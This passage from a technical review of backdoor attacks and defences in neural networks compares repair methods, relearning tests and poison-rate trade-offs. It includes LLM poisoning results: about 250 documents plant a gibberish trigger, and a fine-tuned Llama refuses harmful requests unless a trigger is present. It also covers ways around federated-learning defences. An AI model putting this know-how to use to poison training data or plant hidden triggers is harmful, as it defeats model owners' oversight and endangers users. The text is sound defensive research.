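Iwahana and colleagues do not reconstruct the trigger in the image. They estimate its trigger-activated change (TAC) in the next-to-last layer. Let $h_i$ be the features of clean image $i$ and $w_j$ the final-layer weights for class $j$. For each class $k$, they find the shortest vector $s_k$ that moves every clean image into that class:

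$$\min_{s_k}\tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s_k)\geq 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k.$$

Class $k$ must score at least as high as every other class on every image, ignoring the final layer's bias terms. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this gives 22,500 inequalities for each $k$. Only the hardest image for each rival class matters, so nine inequalities remain, and a standard solver can find the exact answer.

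This method looks for an unusually short vector, as Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small pattern. That vector should belong to the target class. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target's vector was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes. The shortest vector in a clean network was 1.48 standard deviations below the average. The defender then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly both with and without the target's vector added to their features.

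The threshold for calling a vector unusually short depends on the dataset. It was 2 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but 3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where a clean network reached 2.45. A defender with a new dataset would probably need some clean networks to set the threshold. The method also uses the same vector to represent the trigger's effect on every image, which may fit poorly if the effect varies between images.

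### What repairs cost and where they fail

Iwahana and colleagues tested these methods against six attacks, each at a 10 per cent poison rate, using ResNet-18 networks and the CIFAR-10 dataset. Before repair, clean accuracy averaged 93.7 per cent and ASR 99.7 per cent. The last column gives the attack that survived best. Trojan is an early attack with a visible trigger.

| Method | Clean images | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
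|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 2,500 | 92.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% (Blend) |
| FST | 2,500 | 93.4% | 39.9% | 100% (BadNets) |
| SAU | 2,500 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% (Trojan) |
| Fine-Pruning | 2,500 | 93.5% | 19.6% | 100% (BadNets) |
| ANP | 2,500 | 89.9% | 49.3% | 100% (Trojan) |
| CLP | none | 75.7% | 29.3% | 100% (WaNet) |
| Reconstructed TAC | 2,500 | 92.2% | 2.4% | 10.9% (BadNets) |

Pruning typically fails because the defender removes the wrong neurons. Fine-Pruning barely reduced accuracy but left the BadNets backdoor intact, presumably because the backdoor used neurons that were also active on clean images. CLP reduced the WaNet network's clean accuracy from 93.4 to 10.2 per cent while the attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent, so the network was assigning nearly every image to the target class. Over the other five attacks, clean accuracy after CLP averaged 88.8 per cent.

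Fine-tuning can fail because training on clean images does not penalise the network's response to the trigger. FST kept accuracy high but had no effect on BadNets. FT-SAM did slightly better than the reconstruction method on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs it left an average ASR of 34.1 per cent, against 2.4 per cent for reconstruction. SAU reduced ASR on traffic signs to 0.1 per cent, with clean accuracy about a point lower than reconstruction. The reconstruction method is therefore more consistent than FT-SAM but not clearly better than SAU. Iwahana and colleagues describe their reconstruction method's DER on traffic signs as substantially higher than its competitors', but it was 98.0 per cent, against 98.6 per cent for SAU.

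Trigger recovery fails when the defender recovers the wrong trigger. Zhu and colleagues tested it on eight CIFAR-10 attacks, using 5 per cent of the training set as clean data. Neural Cleanse lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) to 28.1 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.9 to 89.2 per cent. Most of the remaining ASR came from two clean-label attacks, SIG at 99.6 per cent and Narcissus at 80.9 per cent. BTI-DBF lowered the average ASR to 16.8 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 85.1 per cent and SIG still succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time. Both methods took more computing time than any other in the comparison.

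Of the methods described here, only CLP works without clean images. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) points out that most leading repair methods assume the defender has a set of clean images, which is a serious limitation in practice.

### Testing whether the backdoor returns

All of these results concern the ASR straight after the repair. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a low ASR meant the backdoor was gone in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They used four attacks: BadNets, Blend, Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, and SSBA, which makes a different trigger for each image. They repaired the networks with five methods, then retrained them for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Depending on the attack, one to ten of these images carried the trigger and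 the target label.

They ran the same test on two controls, a network that never had a backdoor and one repaired with the attacker's real trigger. The table averages the results over the four attacks, for ResNet-18 at a 5 per cent poison rate.

| Network | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
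| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |

The repaired networks looked almost as safe as the controls before the test, but in most of them the backdoor worked again afterwards. Averaged over the main settings, which also included larger networks and other datasets, ASR returned to about 82 per cent in networks repaired with ANP and 85 per cent in those repaired with FST.

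The repairs were usually shallow, but there were exceptions. At a 1 per cent poison rate, a network that ANP had cleaned of a Blend backdoor reached an ASR of only 0.8 per cent after relearning, less than the clean network's 2.8 per cent. I-BAU's repair of BadNets failed completely on ResNet-18 but was more durable on ResNet-50, where ASR returned to 17.9 per cent.

The test needs a clean network as a control because any network will learn a backdoor from enough examples. Min and colleagues used five triggered images for BadNets and warn that ten would have raised a clean network's ASR significantly. They chose the number separately for each attack, from one for Blend to ten for SSBA, so the test does not show which attack comes back most easily.

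An attacker who can retrain a network could simply plant a new backdoor, so the test is mainly useful for finding what a repair has left behind. But Min and colleagues also found that an attacker could exploit these remains without changing the repaired network. They trained a generator to add a small perturbation to each triggered image, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. This raised ASR on the repaired networks by an average of 66 points. At first the perturbations also worked on clean networks, as ordinary adversarial examples do. They had little effect on clean networks once the researchers added a penalty for fooling a network repaired with the real trigger.

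The paper describes this attack as needing only to query the repaired network. However, the generator learned from the outputs of a copy that had already relearned the backdoor, which an outside attacker might not be able to make. Perturbations made for one repair method worked less well on networks repaired by another, where the attack success rate averaged 32.1 per cent.

### Between the backdoored and the cleaned weights

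To explain why the backdoors returned so quickly, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired network, $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1.$$

The mixture of weights is the backdoored network at $t=0$ and the repaired one at $t=1$. For ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20 per cent once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For the network repaired with the real trigger, ASR was at most 2 per cent at that point and stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80 per cent.

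Their explanation is that ordinary repairs move the weights just far enough for the trigger to fail, so a little retraining moves them back. Repair with the real trigger moves the weights much further from the region where the backdoor works. This explanation fits the results, but the mixtures alone do not prove it, because retraining need not follow the straight line between the two networks.

The remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), puts the explanation to the test. The defender uses BTI-DBF to recover a trigger and adds it to some of the clean images, keeping their true labels. Each training step then has three parts:

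1. Start from the current weights $W$ and move a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored weights, to $W+\rho\,\dfrac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}$.
2. Work out how the weights at that point should change to classify the images correctly.
3. Apply that change to $W$.

The backdoor is stronger at the point in step 1 than at $W$, so the training keeps correcting it after the ASR at $W$ has become low. A larger $\rho$ should push the network further away, and for a Blend backdoor on CIFAR-10 it did make relearning harder:

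| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

This is better evidence for the explanation than the mixtures are, because only $\rho$ changed. It also shows a trade-off, since the deepest repair lowered clean accuracy by two points more than the shallowest. Combining BTI-DBF's triggers with FT-SAM did not have the same effect, as ASR returned to at least 92 per cent for all four attacks. The direction of the extra step therefore seems to matter.

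A clean network reached 8.1 per cent in the same test, so for $\rho$ of 0.5 or more the repaired network learned the backdoor less readily than one that had never had it. Training on triggered images with true labels probably taught the network to ignore the trigger. A network can therefore pass a relearning test because it has learned to resist the backdoor, which is useful but not the same as having no trace of it.

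With PAM, ASR after relearning averaged 0.95 to 7.48 per cent in the main settings. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 in most settings, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. But for CIFAR-10 the researchers set $\rho$ to 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, and a defender would not normally know which attack had been used. The researchers suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a chosen level, such as 92 per cent.

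### Later tests of deep removal

Network activations also suggest that repairs are shallow. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) compares the backdoor's effect on the activations of repaired and backdoored networks, layer by layer. Its "backdoor existence coefficient" stayed high after various repairs, even though the ASR was low.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the relearning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and a new repair method, BI-BAU. This form of adversarial unlearning searches for altered images that the backdoored network assigns to the target class but a clean network would still classify correctly. Because the defender has no clean network, the method uses the partly repaired one instead. It alternates between finding such images and training on them. Two added penalties discourage changes to the weights that matter for clean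 images and encourage changes to those that matter for the backdoor. On ResNet-18, the repair took 418 seconds, compared with 308 for standard adversarial training.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| Real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
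| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

BI-BAU clearly did better than the other practical methods. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that it comes close to repair with the real trigger, but this depends on one attack, Refool, which uses reflections as triggers. Refool returned to 70.8 per cent after repair with the real trigger. Without Refool, the averages are 3.3 per cent for the real trigger and 12.6 per cent for BI-BAU. The researchers say that clean networks resist relearning, but their table does not include one, so it is hard to tell whether the Refool repair left something behind or whether any network would learn reflections quickly.

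The results also differ a lot from the earlier ones. For BadNets at a 10 per cent poison rate on ResNet-18, Min and colleagues found that ASR returned to 1.5 per cent after PAM and 100 per cent after ANP. Zhu and colleagues found almost the reverse, with 58.1 per cent after PAM and 3.6 per cent after ANP. The tests may have differed. The later paper says the test added 0.02 per cent of the clean training images, or ten images on CIFAR-10, while the earlier one used 2 per cent. This could be a misprint, because the later paper says it follows the original set-up. Differences in the repairs could matter too. Min and colleagues tried several pruning thresholds for ANP and reported the best result, judged partly by ASR, which a defender without the trigger could not measure.

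Even the ASR immediately after repair can depend heavily on the set-up. FST reduced the ASR of the same BadNets attack to 0.1 per cent in Min and colleagues' tests but left it at 100 per cent in Iwahana and colleagues'.

Measuring activations is no substitute for a relearning test. Zhu and colleagues calculated a rescaled backdoor existence coefficient, where a lower value should mean that less of the backdoor remains. For BadNets, SAU scored 0.17 and ANP 0.62, so SAU seemed to have removed more of the backdoor. But relearning brought the backdoor back to 96.9 per cent after SAU and only 3.6 per cent after ANP.

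They also switched parts of BI-BAU on and off to measure how much clean accuracy is lost through deep removal. Across four attacks, plain adversarial training left an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.3 per cent, which rose to 65.7 per cent after relearning. With the full method, ASR after relearning was only 5.5 per cent, and clean accuracy was 84.2 per cent, compared with 85.1 per cent for plain adversarial training. Without the parts that protect clean accuracy, ASR after relearning was 6.8 per cent and clean accuracy fell to 80.8 per cent. In this experiment, adversarial training itself caused most of the accuracy loss, and making the repair deeper added little.

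### Reporting a claim of removal

Many claims of removal still rest on a fall in ASR. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), for example, reports a repair that cut ASR from 100 to 0 per cent in a model that writes captions for images. A standard score for caption quality hardly changed, from 127.55 to 126.72. This is an excellent result by the weakest standard, but a fall in ASR cannot show whether the backdoor would return. A full report of a repair should include:

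- **ASR before and after the repair**, with a clean network's rate for the same trigger.
- **Accuracy on triggered inputs**, again compared with a clean network. Min and colleagues, Iwahana and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do not list this among their main measures, although the last group's definition of complete unlearning depends on it.
- **Clean accuracy before and after**, for each class as well as overall.
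- **The clean data used**, including the number of images and whether they come from the same source as the training data. The report should also explain how the defender chose settings such as a pruning threshold or $\rho$, since choosing them by ASR requires the trigger.
- **ASR after a relearning test**, with the number of triggered and ordinary images, the number of epochs and the learning rate. A clean network must go through the same test. If it learns the backdoor too, the test used too many triggered images to reveal what the repair left behind.

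## Fewer poisoned examples against a stronger trigger

An attacker who poisons training data must decide how many examples to alter and how strongly to mark them. Altering fewer examples makes an inspector less likely to find one. But the trigger then appears less often during training, so it must be easier to learn, which usually means making it stronger and more visible.

### How faint a trigger can be

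In 2020, Pang and colleagues measured how the attack success rate (ASR) changed as they made a 3-by-3-pixel patch more transparent, while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 3 points. The ASR of most attacks fell sharply once transparency passed 60 per cent. Patch size had less effect. At 80 per cent transparency, enlarging the patch from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10 per cent.

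The conflict looked sharper on complex data, as these ASRs for four of the eight attacks show:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 patch, 80% transparent | ImageNet, 3 × 3 patch, opaque | ImageNet, 7 × 7 patch, 80% transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 90.0% | 11.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 95.2% | 11.6% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.4% | 11.4% |
| IMC | 100.0% | 98.4% | 96.6% |

On the ten-class part of ImageNet, three of the attacks succeeded about 11 per cent of the time with a faint patch, roughly what a failed backdoor would score if the count included target-class images. Complexity may not explain the whole difference from CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet images are also much larger. The 7 by 7 patch covers about 0.1 per cent of an ImageNet image, while the 3 by 3 patch covers 0.9 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image. CIFAR-100 is a fairer comparison because its images are the same size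 as CIFAR-10's. The faint BadNets patch succeeded 64.5 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100, a much smaller drop.

IMC kept its ASR because it optimises the trigger and the network together, which requires control of training. In *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) looked for better triggers for an attacker who can only poison data. They first confirmed the conflict on CIFAR-10 by minimising a weighted sum of the training loss and the trigger's $L_2$ norm. More weight on the loss gave a higher ASR and a larger trigger. Nearly all the change happened within a narrow range of weights, and repeated runs in that range gave very different triggers, so an attacker would struggle to find a good compromise this way.

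LADDER does not combine the aims into one score. It builds triggers from wave patterns, using a transform that splits an image into low frequencies (gradual changes across the picture) and high frequencies (fine detail). An evolutionary algorithm starts with random triggers, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and scores each on three aims:

- a low loss on clean and triggered images, measured by briefly retraining a surrogate network
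- a small $L_2$ norm
- closeness to the lowest frequency, as a stand-in for surviving image preprocessing.

It favours candidates on the trade-off frontier between these aims. On CIFAR-10, most of its triggers combined a high ASR with an $L_2$ norm below 0.4, which the weighted sum had not achieved. Part of the conflict in the earlier experiment therefore came from a poor search rather than a real limit.

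The third aim matters because many systems compress or smooth images before classifying them, which removes fine detail first. Strengthening a trigger should help it survive, but how much it helps depends on the trigger's frequency. If a filter keeps 90 per cent of a low-frequency pattern's amplitude and 5 per cent of a high-frequency one's, the high-frequency trigger would have to start 18 times as strong to have the same amplitude after filtering. Liu and colleagues report that LADDER's triggers achieved 90.2 per cent robustness to preprocessing, 50 per cent higher than earlier attacks on average.

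LADDER fixes the poison rate before the search begins, so these results do not show how many poisoned examples a better trigger would save.

### A model simple enough to solve

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how poison rate trades off against trigger strength for a very simple classifier. The two classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same spread. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger's direction, and labels them as the other class. Because $\pi$ is a share of one class, it is twice the poison rate for the whole training set.

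The classifier computes

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c,$$

and chooses the class by the sign of $f(x)$. Training fits it by least squares. Without feature learning, $\beta$ is zero and the classifier is linear. With feature learning, the direction $u$ lines up with the trigger and training also sets $\beta$, so the classifier can react to points that lie unusually far out in that direction.

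Let $S$ be the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between the classes, and $A$ the trigger strength, both in standard deviations of the data within a class. The trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. For a target ASR of $a$, let $z_a$ be the matching point on the standard normal distribution, which is 1.28 for 90 per cent. When $\pi$ is small, the required trigger strengths are

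$$A_{\text{linear}} = \left(\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/2},\qquad A_{\text{feature}} = \left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/4},\qquad \kappa = \frac{S(S+z_a)}{1+2S^2}.$$

The exponents come from how the classifier uses the trigger. In the linear case, the poisoned points tilt $w$ in proportion to $\pi A$. A triggered test point lies a distance $A$ along that direction, so its score moves in proportion to $\pi A^2$. With feature learning, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi A^2$, and the classifier multiplies it by the square of the trigger's displacement, so the score moves in proportion to $\pi A^4$. To keep the ASR constant while cutting $\pi$ a hundredfold, the attacker needs a trigger $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger in the linear case, but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger with feature learning.

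For $S = 2$, the clean classifier is 97.7 per cent accurate. A 90 per cent target gives $\kappa = 0.729$ and these trigger strengths:

| Share of the class poisoned | Linear | Feature learning, formula | Feature learning, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.2 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 232 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

The last column comes from solving the model's full equations, which do not assume a small $\pi$. At 1 per cent the formula gives a value about a quarter too low, so over this range the hundredfold cut requires a trigger 2.5 times stronger. No trigger can raise the ASR much above 99.4 per cent in either case, because some triggered points still look too much like their true class.

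These shifts are large, since the two class means are only 4 standard deviations apart. But they don't make the trigger visible, because the random variation in an image with 3,072 independent colour values would have a total length of about 55 standard deviations.

The difference between the exponents also affects detection. With 1 per cent of a class poisoned, the guarantee for Spectral Signatures requires a separation of about 24 standard deviations, almost exactly what the linear attack produces. As the attacker poisons fewer examples, the required separation and the linear trigger grow at the same rate, so the attacker gains nothing against this guarantee. With feature learning, the trigger grows more slowly and falls further below the required separation. The test may still detect it, because it examines a trained network's features, where the trigger may stand out more.

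Clean accuracy averaged over the two classes does not change to first order in $\pi$, with or without feature learning. To first order, one class loses as much accuracy as the other gains, about a tenth of a percentage point when $S = 2$ and $\pi$ is 1 per cent.

### Testing the model

Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on artificial data and three pairs of image classes: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For poison rates from 1 to 36 per cent, the required strength fell with slopes close to −1/4 and −1/2, as predicted. However, for each image pair, they fitted a Gaussian distribution and trained on 10,000 points drawn from it rather than on the images themselves. This tests the algebra on realistic means and spreads, but not the assumption that images are Gaussian.

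They also report the following results for $\pi$ of 1 per cent and an $\alpha$ of 3:

| Dataset | ASR, linear | ASR, feature learning | Clean accuracy, linear | Clean accuracy, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28% | 99% | 85% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 97% | 66% | 72% |

Feature learning greatly raised the ASR, but it also raised clean accuracy by 12 points on MNIST. In the theory, both classifiers have the same clean accuracy, so they differ here in some way the theory doesn't cover, and that difference may explain part of the gap in ASR. The linear classifier's 28 per cent ASR on CIFAR-10 is not evidence of a backdoor, because it also misclassified 34 per cent of clean inputs.

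A further experiment used a neural network trained twice, once with its features nearly frozen and once with them free to change. The network with free features needed a smaller trigger at every poison rate on all four datasets. This supports the main conclusion beyond the quadratic classifier, although the slopes of −1/2 and −1/4 come from the simpler model.

The theory assumes that $u$ points exactly along the trigger. When the researchers trained $u$ as well, its overlap with that direction was 95 per cent for a trigger of strength 4 but only 64 per cent at strength 16. Partial overlap may be enough, because they estimate that the less demanding −1/4 rule applies once the overlap exceeds about $\pi^{1/4}$, which is 32 per cent at a 1 per cent poison rate and 10 per cent at 0.01 per cent. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions would typically overlap by less than 2 per cent, so the network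 must still learn something about the trigger.

The model also doesn't cover deep networks, problems with many classes, clean-label attacks, or triggers that are stronger at test time than in training. It assumes unlimited training data, so it includes the poison rate but not the number of poisoned examples.

The paper concludes that a trigger is easier to use in a direction in which the data already vary a lot, but this seems to be backwards. $A$ is the trigger's size relative to that variation, so by the paper's own formulas such a trigger must be larger to reach the same $A$. Hiding a trigger among natural variation therefore makes it weaker for its size, which is another instance of the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness.

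### A near-constant number of documents

The largest test of how the poison rate matters used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

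The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

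In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved checkpoint. Their backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one training batch, perhaps because the model then learned from them in fewer steps.

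The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, the attack passed 80 per cent ASR with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes across the same range.

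The researchers also fitted formulas to these results. The formula for Llama predicts an ASR of 80 per cent with about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. Such formulas are only a rough guide. The one for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts that 32 to 37 examples would give the same ASR, well below the number needed in the experiments. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

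The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant only while other conditions stay the same. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 training examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for an 80 per cent attack success rate from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero.

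The researchers followed one pretraining backdoor into post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. After they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, its ASR fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the new examples directly discouraged the hidden behaviour, which a real defender might not know about. The researchers did not test the gibberish backdoor this way, and they say they have not assessed realistic post-training.

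Seddik and Seddik present their theory as an explanation for why the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, but the theory does not easily account for that result. In their model, ASR depends on $\pi A^4$. With the same trigger, the attacker therefore needs the same share of poisoned examples however large the dataset is, so 20 times as much clean data requires 20 times as many poisoned examples. Keeping the number fixed would require a trigger about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues kept both the number and the trigger the same, and the attack still worked.

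The difference may come from what the clean data contain. In the Gaussian model, clean points vary in the trigger's direction, so each one tends to weaken the classifier's response to it. A rare phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so more clean documents do little to prevent the model from learning it. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, the trade-off between poison rate and trigger strength should be weak for triggers unlike anything in the clean data and stronger for triggers that resemble natural variation.

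### Number or share

The number of poisoned examples is a good measure of the attacker's effort, since the attacker has to write each one and get it into the training data. If the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows, the attack gets no harder and the attacker has more places to plant the examples.

The poisoned share of the documents, $s$, determines how many an inspector must read at random to find a poisoned one. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the inspector must read about $3/s$ documents. If all documents are equally long, that is about 86,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model and 1.9 million for the 13-billion-parameter one.

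An automatic filter can check every document, but it raises more false alarms as the dataset grows. At an average of 1,680 tokens per document, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean documents would raise about 155,000 false alarms while looking for 250 poisoned ones. For the smallest model, it would raise about 7,000. A filter that looks for groups of similar documents depends more on the number of poisoned documents, because 250 documents with the same rare phrase followed by gibberish form the same suspicious group in a dataset of any size.

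A claim that an attack is stealthy because it poisons little data should therefore give both the number and the share of poisoned examples, along with the trigger and the size of the training set. For the gibberish backdoor, a larger training set lowered the poisoned share, which made the poisoned documents harder to find by random inspection. This did not require a stronger trigger or reduce the attack's success, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. However, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100.

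## Whether resistance to removal costs stealth

An attacker would like a backdoor that is both hard to find and hard to remove. A simple argument suggests that gaining on one of these aims means losing on the other:

1. A defender can change a model only as far as clean accuracy allows.
2. A backdoor survives if erasing it would take a larger change than that.
3. Erasing it takes such a large change only if the network responds strongly to the trigger.
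4. A strong response leaves a larger footprint.

If all four premises hold, making a backdoor more durable also makes it easier to find. The argument applies only to defenders who want to keep the model, because a defender who can train a new one doesn't need to preserve the old one's accuracy.

### Stronger triggers and harder unlearning

Some of the most direct evidence comes from an attack designed to be removable. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who wants to erase the backdoor after using it, so that a later audit finds nothing. The attacker poisons correctly labelled images and later asks the model's owner to delete some of them, as privacy law sometimes allows. The owner then uses machine unlearning, which adjusts the trained weights to cancel the influence of the deleted images. Anything that makes this backdoor harder to erase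 would help an attacker who wanted a durable one.

The CIFAR-10 experiment varied a multiplier that sets the trigger's strength. The last column shows the attack success rate (ASR) after unlearning as a share of the original ASR.

| Trigger strength | ASR | ASR after unlearning | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 71.8% | 9.7% | 14% |
| 0.08 | 98.4% | 25.1% | 26% |
| 0.12 | 99.9% | 44.4% | 44% |
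| 0.16 | 99.8% | 41.2% | 41% |
| 0.20 | 99.8% | 40.1% | 40% |

A stronger trigger, which changes the image more, makes the backdoor harder to remove up to a strength of 0.12, as the argument implies. Above that, increasing the strength doesn't make removal any harder.

The results for the poison rate are harder to interpret. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 5 per cent increased the ASR after unlearning from 5.3 to 25.1 per cent. However, in the stated set-up the owner unlearns 250 images each time. In a training set of 50,000, that is every poisoned image at the lower rate but only a tenth of them at the higher one. If the researchers kept to this number, the backdoor may have survived at 5 per cent because the owner never unlearned the other 2,250 poisoned images.

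The same experiments support the premise about clean accuracy. The lighter of two unlearning methods lowered clean accuracy from 94.3 to 90.1 per cent. The heavier one cut the attack success rate to 4.4 per cent but also cut clean accuracy to 82.9 per cent, which many owners would not accept.

The way the attack was trained mattered as well as trigger strength. Song and colleagues trained a generator to produce triggers that work on a backdoored network and fail on its unlearned copy. These aims conflicted, with a cosine similarity of about −0.65 between their gradients (−1 means exactly opposite directions). Using a fixed set of poisoned images and removing part of the conflicting gradient brought the similarity to about −0.35. The attack success rate before unlearning was about 98 per cent with or without these steps, but after unlearning it was 68.6 per cent without them and 25.1 per cent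 with them. Two equally effective backdoors can therefore differ greatly in durability. Song and colleagues did not compare the traces these two versions left inside the network, so the more durable one may also have been easier to find.

### Larger updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes, called an update, to a central aggregator, which combines the updates. A malicious client can send an update that contains a backdoor. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, describe such attacks by how far the average malicious update lies from the average honest one:

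$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[u_{\text{malicious}}]\,\big\|_2.$$

Defences can be divided into two types. The first rejects unusual updates or limits their influence, and should work best when the size of the attacker's update, $\delta$, is large. The second fine-tunes the combined model on clean data, and should work best when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor takes less retraining to erase. Suppose the first type stops every attack with $\delta$ above $\delta_1$, and the second removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below $\delta_2$. The attacker then has to keep $\delta$ between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, and has no room if $\delta_2 \geq \delta_1$. This is the same argument as before, with $\delta$ as the footprint.

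Fenaux and colleagues tested backdoor attacks in federated learning on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients and an attacker who knew the defence and saw every honest update. When one malicious client sent ordinary backdoored updates, fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images removed the backdoor. When the client scaled its updates up, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 87.5 per cent. This is good evidence that a larger change to the weights can make a backdoor harder to remove.

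They also tested Krum, a defence that accepts only the update closest to its neighbours. The attacker moved the malicious update towards the honest average until Krum accepted it. A single malicious client achieved an ASR of 97.3 per cent this way. But an update small enough to pass Krum lost most of its effect when the aggregator then fine-tuned the model, and ASR was only 26.9 per cent even with eight malicious clients.

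Two other combinations of detection and fine-tuning held the ASR to 13.7 and 35.5 per cent with eight malicious clients. The researchers call all three combinations undefeated, but they appear to count an attack as successful only if its ASR exceeds 50 per cent. The defences also reduced accuracy on clean images to between 74.9 and 79.6 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for an undefended model.

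In theory, every defence of the first type stops any sufficiently large update, but two of the defences tested do not. Norm bounding shrinks an oversized update to a fixed length but keeps its direction, so the backdoor still gets in. One malicious client achieved an ASR of 90.5 per cent against it. Median-of-means averages the updates in small groups and takes the median of the averages. Two malicious clients with greatly enlarged updates achieved 99.8 per cent against it. These two defences also performed worst when combined with fine-tuning: norm bounding failed against four malicious clients and median-of-means against two. A large update therefore makes an attack less stealthy only if the defence identifies and rejects outliers.

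The footprint in these experiments is also unusually easy to see, because the aggregator receives each client's update separately and can compare them. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot do this. The attacker who faced Krum also did not train the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the detector is also the best attack on the combination, but this follows only if the size of the update alone determines durability.

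### Backdoors that share the network's ordinary features

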